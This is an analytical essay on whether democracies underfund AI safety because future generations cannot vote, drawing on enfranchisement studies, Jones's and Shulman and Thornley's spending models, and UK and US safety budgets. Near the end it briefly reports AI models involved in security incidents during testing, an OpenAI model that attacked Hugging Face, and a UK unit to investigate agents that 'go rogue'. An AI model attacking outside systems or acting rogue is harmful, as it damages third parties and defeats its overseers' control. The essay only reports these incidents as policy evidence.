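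Living people can also say what they want. In one survey that Fujiwara reports, 57% of Brazilian women said the main problem with public health care was that it was hard to be seen. A state legislator who wanted their votes could ask for another clinic, and it might open within a year. Fujiwara chose to study newborn babies partly because their health responds so quickly to changes in care. Nobody today can survey the people of 2150, and anyone who tries to help them now will not live to see the results.

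The effect of extending the vote also depends on the type of good. Public clinics mainly help people who cannot afford private care, so most voters had little reason to pay for them before poorer Brazilians gained an effective vote. Existing voters already have their own reason to pay for safeguards against human extinction, so extra votes might change that spending less.

A larger electorate does not always help later generations. Suppose newly enfranchised voters want more nurses, and the government pays for them by cancelling a bridge that would have lasted eighty years. This helps living people but may leave future people worse off. The American and Brazilian studies measured the gains to children and poorer mothers, but not any losses to later generations.

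Miller's result is more relevant than Fujiwara's to future people, because American children depended on other people's votes, as future people must. But the mothers who voted in 1920 could see their own children fall ill, and voters today have no such tie to people in 2150.

### Voting to leave something for later players

Some evidence points the other way. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which each group of players decides how much of a shared resource to leave for the next group. Groups of five played online, with 100 units to divide among themselves (Harvard Gazette, 2014). When players decided individually how much to take, free-riders depleted the resource for later groups. When groups voted on the amount, they consistently preserved it.

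Voting can help even when it does not make anyone more generous. Suppose the 100 units grow back if the group takes no more than 50, and disappear for good if it takes more. Four players want to take 10 each, and the fifth wants 20. If they all take what they want, the total is 60 and the next group gets nothing. If everyone has to take the median of the five proposals, each player takes 10, so the total is 50 and the resource survives.

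If three of the five players had wanted 20, the same vote would have destroyed the resource. Hauser and colleagues accept that selfish people would vote to take too much. Voting helped in their game because most players were willing to leave something for strangers and could restrain the minority who were not. It also reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did.

The experiment does not show whether voting made more people feel responsible for later players or only gave confidence to people who already felt responsible, a question raised in a post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a philosophy centre. The difference matters outside the laboratory because an election could not protect future people if too few voters cared about them to begin with.

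The game was also much simpler than politics. The players knew how much they could take without destroying the resource. They gave up a few units by holding back, and no industry paid for advertisements urging them to take more. A government that decides how fast AI development should go cannot know where the danger begins, and slowing down might delay a medicine its own voters need.

Hauser and colleagues found that voting preserved the resource only if the result bound everyone. That condition is hard to meet for AI. If American voters decided to slow the development of the most capable systems, their decision would not bind a company in China.

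### Democracies and autocracies

Even if democracies neglect the future, other governments may neglect it more. An autocrat does not face an election in four years, and one who expects his daughter to rule after him has a reason to look after the country. But an autocrat who fears a coup may not plan beyond next month. He can also ignore most of the people alive now, as well as those not yet born.

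The most direct attempt at a comparison is the Intergenerational Solidarity Index. McQuilkin (2018), in *Doing Justice to the Future*, built it to measure how much countries invest or sacrifice for the wellbeing of future generations. It combines nine national statistics:

| Area | What the index measures |
|---|---|
| Environment | Forest degradation, share of low-carbon energy, carbon footprint |
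| Economy | Adjusted net savings, current account balance, wealth inequality |
| Society | Pupils per primary teacher, fertility rate, child mortality adjusted for GDP |

The writer Roman Krznaric published a revised version in his 2020 book *The Good Ancestor*. According to FDSD, a charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries were democracies and 21 of the 25 lowest-scoring were autocracies. On a scale from 0 to 100, democracies averaged 60 and autocracies 42.

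Writing for openDemocracy, Krznaric called the index the most rigorous of its kind. He is not a neutral judge, since he published the new version and analysed it with McQuilkin. There are also good reasons to doubt that the index measures what its name suggests.

McQuilkin's definition covers investments and sacrifices intended to benefit future generations, but the statistics measure only outcomes. Nepal, for example, has one of the highest scores. A Nepalese farmer who has never owned a car has a small carbon footprint, but probably not because he is making a sacrifice for future generations.

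Some of the statistics are ambiguous. People who think the world is overcrowded and people who want more good lives to be lived will disagree about whether a high birth rate is good for the future. The current account, which roughly tracks whether a country is lending to or borrowing from the rest of the world, is also ambiguous. If a country borrowed abroad to pay for clean energy, as Rendall suggested, its current account would worsen, although later generations might be much better off.

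The gap between democracies and autocracies may also have other causes. Some autocracies export oil and burn a lot of it at home. Others are poor or have recently been at war. According to the page that presents the *Intergenerational Solidarity Index*, scores are related to state fragility as well as to democracy. A country recovering from a civil war may have crowded classrooms whether or not it holds elections.

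None of the index's nine statistics measures protection against rare catastrophes, which is its largest omission for AI safety. A country could rank first without spending anything on preparing for a pandemic or testing dangerous AI systems.

A high ranking would not show that democracies do enough, either. In the earlier worked example, voters with a weight of 60 bought 60 units of safety when the best amount for everyone was 210. If a small ruling group with a weight of 10 had made the decision and paid for it instead, considering only itself, it would have bought 10 units. The democracy would therefore provide six times as much safety as the autocracy, but less than a third of the best amount.

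### Three claims about democracy and the future

People who say that democracies neglect the future may mean that democracies are short-sighted, that they are more short-sighted than other regimes, or that future people's lack of a vote is the reason. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

American disaster policy strongly supports the claim that democracies are short-sighted, but the claim doesn't hold in every case. Healy and Malhotra point out that the US government invested heavily in airport security after the September 11 attacks, and they suspect it may have spent too much. Airport security is also a form of prevention, but every passenger can see it. Democracies seem to be worst at preventing dangers that voters have not seen recently, which for now include most of the severe harms people fear from AI.

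There is little evidence that democracies are more short-sighted than other regimes. The Intergenerational Solidarity Index suggests the opposite, but it is too crude to settle the matter. The record of autocracies therefore does not support handing decisions about AI to an unelected body for the sake of future generations.

The claim that democracies neglect people because they cannot vote is the hardest to test. Most long-term policies both delay the benefits and give them to different people. A better experiment would hold the delay fixed. Researchers could ask some residents of a border town to pay for a flood wall that will protect their own houses in twenty years, and others to pay for one that will protect a foreign town in twenty years. If support was equally low for both walls, the delay or doubt about the wall would explain it. If support was much lower for the foreign town's wall,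 that would suggest that people without a vote are at risk of neglect.

None of the studies described here ran that test. Miller's study comes closest to showing that lacking the vote matters, since American children did better once more of the adults who cared about them could vote. This makes the claim worth taking seriously for children, but for future people it is still a plausible guess. Its importance for AI safety depends on how much safety present voters would choose if they thought only of themselves.

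## How much safety present voters would pay for, and what future people add

US government agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death to decide whether a safer road junction or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. Suppose each of 10,000 workers would give up $1,000 a year in pay for a job where the yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 lower. Together they give up $10 million a year, and on average one more of them survives each year. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death, which for most people would be everything they have.

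Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of death, or they can look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. US agencies mostly rely on wage data. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

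The economist Charles Jones applies this price to AI, without counting future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But the $100,000 is for protecting all the years a person has left, perhaps 40, so it makes sense to spread the payment out. If the danger will arrive within ten to twenty years, the payment comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year, assuming the money removes the whole risk.

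Jones compares it with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%.

### Jones's model

The simple sum ignores how much safety the money buys. Jones adds this in a model of one average person, who divides an income y between consumption, c, and safety, x. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Otherwise people live on and enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

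u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that comes from consumption, and β makes later benefits count slightly less, by 1% a year. The best choice is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar spent on anything else:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that one more dollar of safety brings, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Economists call an equation of this kind a first-order condition. Jones rearranges it so that s, the share of income that goes to safety, depends on three factors:

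s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. At that rate, spending 1% more would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%.
- Risk is the chance of extinction that remains. Jones uses 1% over the next two decades.
- The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so $10 million is worth about 180 years.

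Multiplying them gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP. This is a rough lower bound, since effectiveness also changes with the amount spent.

The best amount to spend depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk, which Jones has to assume. In his baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best amount is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year.

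Jones then adds future people equal in number to the present population. He values each of their lives at twice an average American's remaining life, because they have their whole lives ahead of them. The best amount to spend rises to 29.5% of GDP.

The added money reduces the risk much less than the first 15.8% did. Present people who thought only of themselves would cut the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Nearly doubling the budget for the sake of future people would cut it by another 0.11 points. In this case, a government that ignored future people but served its own voters well would still give future people about three-quarters of the protection they could want.

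*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), a later version published as a book chapter, has the same headline figures. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports the same average from Jones's simulations. A draft from January 2025 called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", but by March Jones had changed this to "could be optimal".

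### When the best amount is zero

Nobody knows the values of these inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations and drew the inputs at random each time. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of that share. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the danger was between 5 and 20 years away.

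| | Present people only | With an equal number of future people |
|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| Simulations in which zero is best | 33.1% | 15.0% |
| Simulations in which at least 1% is best | 65.1% | 84.2% |

People's beliefs about the risk affect optimal safety spending about as much as counting future people does. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10% and again counted only present people, the optimal share to spend averaged 20.7%, and spending nothing was best in 12.8% of simulations.

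Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it, and most often when both are true. Spending is worthwhile if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of protection. In the baseline case, it buys about $4 worth for present people (Jones's own rougher formula gives $3). If the risk were five times lower, it would buy only about 85 cents' worth, and a selfish person would keep the dollar. Counting future people as well would raise its value to about $3, enough to justify spending it.

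With Jones's other baseline inputs, his equation implies that present people should pay nothing for AI safety if the risk is below about 0.24%. Including future people lowers that cutoff to about 0.06%. If the risk is 0.1%, then, present voters have no selfish reason to pay, but spending about 5% of GDP would be right once future people count.

In about 18 of every 100 simulations, counting future people determines whether to spend anything at all. In those cases, the missing votes of future people could explain the whole shortfall. But 18% is not the probability that the real world is one of those cases, because Jones chose the ranges and treated every value within them as equally likely. Somebody who is confident that the risk is above 1% would give much less weight to the cases in which present people pay nothing.

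### Pricing a decade of prevention

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should spend much more for the sake of people already alive, but they start from particular projects. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the chance of disaster over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. Since at least five of every nine people would die, an American's chance of being killed this way in the next decade is about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

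The projects include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley estimate that ten years of these projects would cost the United States about $320 billion, and they allow $400 billion to be safe. They assume that the projects would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which means preventing one in one of every thousand possible worlds that fit what we know about ours.

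The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit comes later than the cost, so they discount it at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.
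5. Americans alive today would enjoy about 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion.

Both totals are higher than the $400 billion cost. The remaining 20% would go mostly to children born before the catastrophe, so even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a few future people.

Most of these assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate, and they assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets no benefit until the tenth year. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. If they use that figure, value a life at $11.8 million and apply a 3% discount rate, the benefits are about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. The pandemic projects might be worthwhile even if nothing worse than COVID-19 ever happens. That pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion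 by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley set aside only a small part of this budget, up to $10 billion over the decade, for AI safety and governance, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. By their valuation, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

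Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over ten years is $1 billion a year. In most of Jones's simulations, present people can justify spending 1% of US GDP, or about $310 billion a year. Both figures are more than governments now spend, but the second is about 300 times the first. They differ partly because Shulman and Thornley price projects that people have already proposed, while Jones asks at what point further spending would stop being worthwhile. His answer assumes that there will be something useful to buy up to that point.

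### How much would voters accept?

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue instead that we should prevent catastrophes because extinction would stop an enormous number of good lives from being lived. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government shouldn't use this argument, because it could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

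Jones's figure of 29.5% of GDP counts one future person for each person alive. The more cautious estimates described earlier put the number closer to 10,000. With 10,000 in his equation, the best amount to spend on safety is more than 90% of GDP for ten years. The risk would still be about 0.5%, because no amount of spending can remove that part.

Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do if it took this argument seriously. It could cut spending on pensions, parks and many kinds of medical care to pay for prevention. It could offer scientists high salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or maintain permanently isolated underground colonies to rebuild civilisation after a disaster. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. They also see moral objections to imposing it on voters.

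They think giving it up would do little harm to future people. The best ways to prevent extinction, including AI safety research, also save enough present lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each project a government funds leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys humanity's prospects, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter of a point.

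Someone could reply that elected leaders don't have to wait for voters to want something. People vote for politicians partly because they trust their judgement, and they admire leaders who acted on moral grounds before most of the public agreed, as some did in ending slavery. A president who funds a modest programme for the sake of people born in 2200, and then defends it at the next election, has done nothing undemocratic. A policy can also fail a cost-benefit test without being undemocratic, for example a safety rule that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life on average.

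This reply is right about what leaders may do, but voters would remove any government that tried to take 90% of their income. Shulman and Thornley's claim is strongest as a prediction about policies that cost voters far more than they are willing to pay. It leaves governments a lot of room to do somewhat more for future people than voters would choose to do.

The prediction may also be too optimistic about the alternative, a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, which Shulman and Thornley expect voters to accept because it would be good for them. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that American voters rewarded spending on disaster preparedness, even though each dollar spent saved perhaps $15. Shulman and Thornley do recognise the problem, noting that few people find it worthwhile to campaign for a safer world because they would bear much of the burden and get only a small part of the benefit.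 They hope that longtermists will do the campaigning.

### Refuges and other pure longtermist goods

Some projects would do a lot for future people and almost nothing for present ones. Shulman and Thornley call these "pure longtermist goods". Their main example is a large, well-stocked refuge whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. If it had places for 10,000 Americans, each citizen would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of getting in. Hardly anyone would pay much for a chance that small, but the refuge could determine whether humanity recovers from a catastrophe or goes extinct.

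A government could still fund refuges without going against voters' wishes. Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens would pay to honour their moral commitments, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. There is some precedent for this. When the US Department of Justice assessed rules on access to public buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

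One objection is that counting people's concern for others exaggerates the benefits. If I care about my neighbour, I am pleased that she gets a safer street but sorry that she has to pay for it, and an analysis should count both. Shulman and Thornley answer that future people will not have to pay for the refuges. That is true if present taxpayers cover the cost, but not if the government borrows the money, as Rendall suggests for other kinds of prevention.

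It is hard to know how much people would give. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of participants judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when participants were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. This suggests that many people have not thought about the long term. But someone who tells a researcher that extinction is uniquely bad may still object to paying the $5.

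Refuges fit the four-step argument about missing votes better than most AI safety work does. Voters have selfish reasons to stop an AI system from killing them next decade, but almost none to build a shelter they will never enter or to prevent a lock-in that would harm only people born after 2150. A government that perfectly followed the preferences of selfish voters would still neglect both.

### How large is the risk?

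Jones accepts that estimates of the risk are uncertain and treats 1% as a reasonable benchmark, though many experts give higher estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* gives reasons to be wary of such surveys. People are bad at judging small probabilities, tend to be overconfident, and give different answers when the wording changes. He also quotes critics who think the survey approached the subject from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley, who rely on similar estimates, concede that AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly after minor changes to the questions.

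How much an error in the risk estimate matters depends on its size. In Jones's baseline case, someone who thinks the true risk is half as large should still want to spend 8.3% of GDP on safety. If the true risk is a tenth as large, present people should spend nothing.

Lashkari asks whether a government that cannot assign a probability to the danger should plan for the worst plausible case. Planning this way does not settle the budget unless the government has some idea of what its money can achieve. If the worst case were simply a 10% risk, it would be a reason to spend more. But in the worst case of all, the danger is high and spending does nothing to reduce it, so any money spent is wasted.

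Lashkari also mentions existential catastrophes that kill nobody, such as a permanent concentration of economic and political power. Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley count these, because the value of a statistical life covers only the risk of death. Counting them would raise the optimal amount of spending, probably more for the sake of future people than for present ones, who would live under a dictatorship for decades at most.

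### What the money would buy

There is even less evidence about how well safety spending works than about the risk. Jones assumes that spending a full year's US GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate, $400 billion over a decade would lower it by about 0.0045 points. Shulman and Thornley assume the same amount would lower it by 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much, although their spending also goes to preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

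The table below uses Jones's equation to show how the answer changes when money is more or less effective. His other baseline assumptions stay the same, including a 1% risk if nobody spends anything.

| Effectiveness of money | Best share of GDP: present people only | Best share of GDP: future people too | Remaining risk: present people only | Remaining risk: future people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
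| A fifth of Jones's baseline | 0% | 30% | 1.00% | 0.83% |
| Jones's baseline | 15.8% | 29.5% | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| Twenty times Jones's baseline | 3.2% | 4.1% | 0.51% | 0.50% |

If spending on safety is very effective, present people buy almost all the useful safety for their own sake, and counting future people justifies little more. If it is ineffective, present people spend nothing for their own sake, and only the value of future lives can justify spending anything. So the more promising someone thinks AI safety research is, the less they should blame a shortfall in safety spending on future people's lack of a vote.

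Some safety work could even increase the risk, which Jones's model does not allow. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an "OOM" is a factor of ten) points out that many people who try to reduce the risk from AI accuse others in the field of making it worse.

It may also be impossible to buy safety without affecting the rest of AI development. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. Lashkari makes the milder point that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops. If so, much of the cost of safety would be delayed cures and income, and little of it would appear in a government budget. Jones's comparison with COVID-19 already includes this kind of cost, since most of the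 4% of GDP was lost business. He assumes here that AI development will go ahead, and leaves the trade-off between growth and risk to a separate 2024 paper.

Spending 1% of GDP on a single danger would have a precedent, since Lashkari puts current US spending on limiting climate change at between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP. He puts investment in AI at about 1%, so Jones's baseline of 15.8% would mean spending about 16 times as much on making AI safe as on building it. It is hard to imagine where enough competent researchers would come from.

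Instead of choosing a ten-year budget in advance, a government could spend a small fraction of 1% of GDP for two years, see whether the research produces anything useful, and then decide whether to continue. Lashkari notes that people will learn more about the danger as they develop and use AI. In slides from August 2025, Jones called a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, "straightforward to justify".

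### From one life to everyone's

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from people who face risks of around 1 in 10,000, but Jones applies the value to a risk 100 times as large. A worker who gives up $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not be able to give up $100,000 to avoid the larger one. Jones's model partly accounts for this, because each further dollar is more painful to give up as people have less left to live on. This is one reason his baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP, while a simpler approximation in the same paper gives 40%.

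Jones's average person is 40, and the result depends heavily on age. He values the 30 years this person will have left a decade from now at $7.5 million, or $250,000 a year. At that rate, a 70-year-old who expects to live to 85 will have only five years left by then, worth $1.25 million, and should want the government to spend nothing in the baseline case. A ten-year-old who expects to live to 80 should want it to spend about 23% of GDP, but cannot vote. US agencies normally use the same value of life at every age, and most 70-year-olds care about somebody younger. Still, an electorate of selfish older voters would pay for much less safety than Jones's average person would, which would leave children worse off, as well as future people.

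Both calculations assume that the death of everyone is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that people behave as if it were. She looks at asteroids, which could also kill everyone and from which a country cannot protect only its own citizens. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that the agency's work has halved the danger from asteroids, at a cost of at most about $3 billion. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average, so the United States spent about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation.

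If Americans valued their lives at a tenth of Jones's figure, the first dollar spent on AI safety would buy about 42 cents' worth of protection, so his baseline estimate of how much to spend for present people's sake would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

But Chevalier does not conclude that Jones's value is wrong. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether a government is doing enough about a danger they have never seen, or each country may hope another will pay. In a 2023 survey that she cites, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not monitor asteroids that might hit the Earth. The low spending may come from the same political failures that Jones's figure could help to measure. If so, a government that used the spending to set the value of a life would build those failures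 into its answer.

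## What is spent on AI safety and how to explain a shortfall

AI safety spending is easiest to measure in the budgets of two government bodies that test advanced AI systems, one in Britain and one in the United States.

### Public budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before companies release them and looks for ways to make them safer. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, it is the world's best-funded agency of this kind. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT 2025) put AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. Mint's £240 million figure is the total for those four years. A fixed £60 million will buy a little less each year as salaries rise.

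In October 2026 the government promised the AI Security Institute (AISI) another £120 million. The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), gives no period for the spending. If AISI spends the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have an extra £40 million a year, for a total of £100 million a year. AISI also lists more than £15 million in research grants, but these probably come out of the same budget, so adding them could count them twice.

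The £120 million belongs to a larger package. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, puts the part for AI security at more than £415 million. Another £40 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), will pay for a unit that investigates AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they go rogue. That clearly counts as AI safety. The £165 million for biosecurity is harder to classify, because a laboratory that detects new germs helps as much against one from a poultry farm as against one designed with AI.

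The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would give it $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* puts NIST's whole budget for AI research at $55 million, including CAISI's share. In mid-November 2026, six weeks into the new fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of the next spending bill.

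These figures leave out the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the makers of general-purpose AI models, and similar bodies elsewhere. They also leave out safety research that ordinary science agencies pay for under other headings.

### Donors and AI companies

Private donors also fund AI safety. Brown Political Review's *Governing for the Future, Paying in the Present* describes a $15 million gift in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The gift was 50% larger than CAISI's annual budget, although RAND works on many subjects besides AI. It is hard to estimate total donations from single gifts like this.

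AI companies probably spend much more, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a leading laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, 50% for developing more capable systems and 45% for serving customers. Other figures are promises or proposals. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. But the company is growing quickly, and if its computing power grows tenfold, the pledged amount will be only 2% of the new total.

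A company's own accountants might struggle to say what counts as safety spending. An engineer who trains a system to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also easier to sell.

### Actual spending and the benchmarks

The table compares American public spending with the benchmarks from Jones and from Shulman and Thornley. It also includes a guess at company spending, which assumes that 5% of all US investment in AI goes to safety. Lashkari estimates total US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP.

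| | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 10 million | 0.00003% |
| All AI research at NIST | 55 million | 0.0002% |
| Shulman and Thornley's budget for AI safety and governance | 1 billion | 0.003% |
| Companies, if 5% of AI investment went to safety | 15 billion | 0.05% |
| The amount Jones calls "straightforward to justify" | 100 billion | 0.3% |
| The benchmark of 1% of GDP | 310 billion | 1% |

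CAISI gets about $1 for every $31,000 that investors and companies put into AI in the United States. It costs each American 3 cents a year, while the 1% benchmark would cost about $900. Britain spends a larger share of its GDP, but AISI's £60 million is still only about 0.002%. Spending all £455 million of the British government's new security money in one year would be about 0.015%.

The largest part of the total, company spending, is therefore unknown outside the companies. If companies spend $15 billion a year, the country already exceeds Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion, though they had in mind public projects that a company has little reason to fund. Even then, total spending would be about a twentieth of the 1% benchmark.

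A small safety budget doesn't prove that a government is doing too little about safety. In a third of Jones's simulations, people alive today should spend nothing on it. Governments can also make companies pay for safety by requiring them to test their systems, which costs taxpayers very little.

But governments do have money for AI in general. AISI's £60 million is about 0.4% of the up to £14.1 billion that DSIT (2026) plans to spend on research and development in 2026/27. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, the country's main research funder has set aside £1.6 billion for AI over four years, nearly seven times what the government had planned for AISI. The American pledge reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) would fund CAISI for 500 years.

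### Five explanations and what they predict

Several things could keep safety spending this low, and they would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Future people have no vote | Present voters are content with the safety they get, and the worst gaps are in projects that help only later generations |
| Voters are short-sighted | Spending jumps after a visible incident and fades when people forget it |
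| States free-ride on one another | Countries with less at stake leave the spending to countries with more |
| Developers and investors are organised, but those who benefit from safety are not | The industry outspends its critics and opposes safety budgets |
| Officials doubt the risk, or doubt that money would reduce it | Officials call the danger small, or cannot say what more money would buy |

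### Do present voters want more safety?

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 US elections said AI will harm society more than it will help. An exit poll suits this question well because it samples only people who have just voted.

It is less clear how much the issue matters to them. In the same exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation). But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported days before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. These findings are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors and still care most about food prices.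 The exit poll also asked about AI and data centers in a single question, and HR NEWS notes that opposition to data centers has more to do with electricity bills than with abstract fears, so someone who votes against a data center because her bill has gone up may have no opinion on whether CAISI needs more staff.

Another reason election results are hard to interpret is that party may have mattered more than AI. Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, who designed two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won US House seats, but Democrats did well almost everywhere. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House. Several Republicans backed by advocates of stricter AI rules lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

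The state laws are better evidence. Legislators in Colorado, California and New York are elected by the same voters as their states' members of Congress, and they passed AI laws while Congress was still debating a national one. They probably would not have done this if their voters were content with things as they were.

The evidence suggests that present voters want more protection from AI than they get, which counts against non-voters' lack of a vote as the main cause of the shortfall. It doesn't show how much voters would pay. A voter who says the government should do more might be happy with CAISI if it cost 30 cents per person but strongly object if it cost $900. A useful poll would ask about several specific amounts and specify where the money would come from.

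The other sign that missing votes affect spending is neglect of projects that help only later generations, and it is easier to find. Britain's new package pays for protection against cyberattacks, germs and rogue agents, all of which threaten people alive now. techUK's breakdown of the package includes nothing like a refuge for rebuilding civilisation or research on preventing lock-in. Missing votes may well explain that gap, even if they don't explain why CAISI has only $10 million.

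### Spending after a scare

Short-sighted voters reward governments for responding to dangers they have just seen, and British spending fits this pattern. In October 2025 the government planned to hold AISI's budget flat for four years. During 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The government then promised AISI twice its annual budget in new money. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the incidents as adding to the pressure on governments.

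A sensible government that was learning about the danger would have done the same, because an incident is evidence of how large a risk is, as well as making it vivid. If AISI's budget shrinks after a few quiet years even though the systems have become more capable, forgetfulness is a better explanation than learning. Interest in the New Orleans levees, for example, faded in less than two years.

The United States has not yet responded in the same way in its budget. At a hearing in July 2026, Obernolte argued for strengthening CAISI, citing OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. As of mid-November, Congress still had not passed a new budget.

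### Why Britain spends more than America

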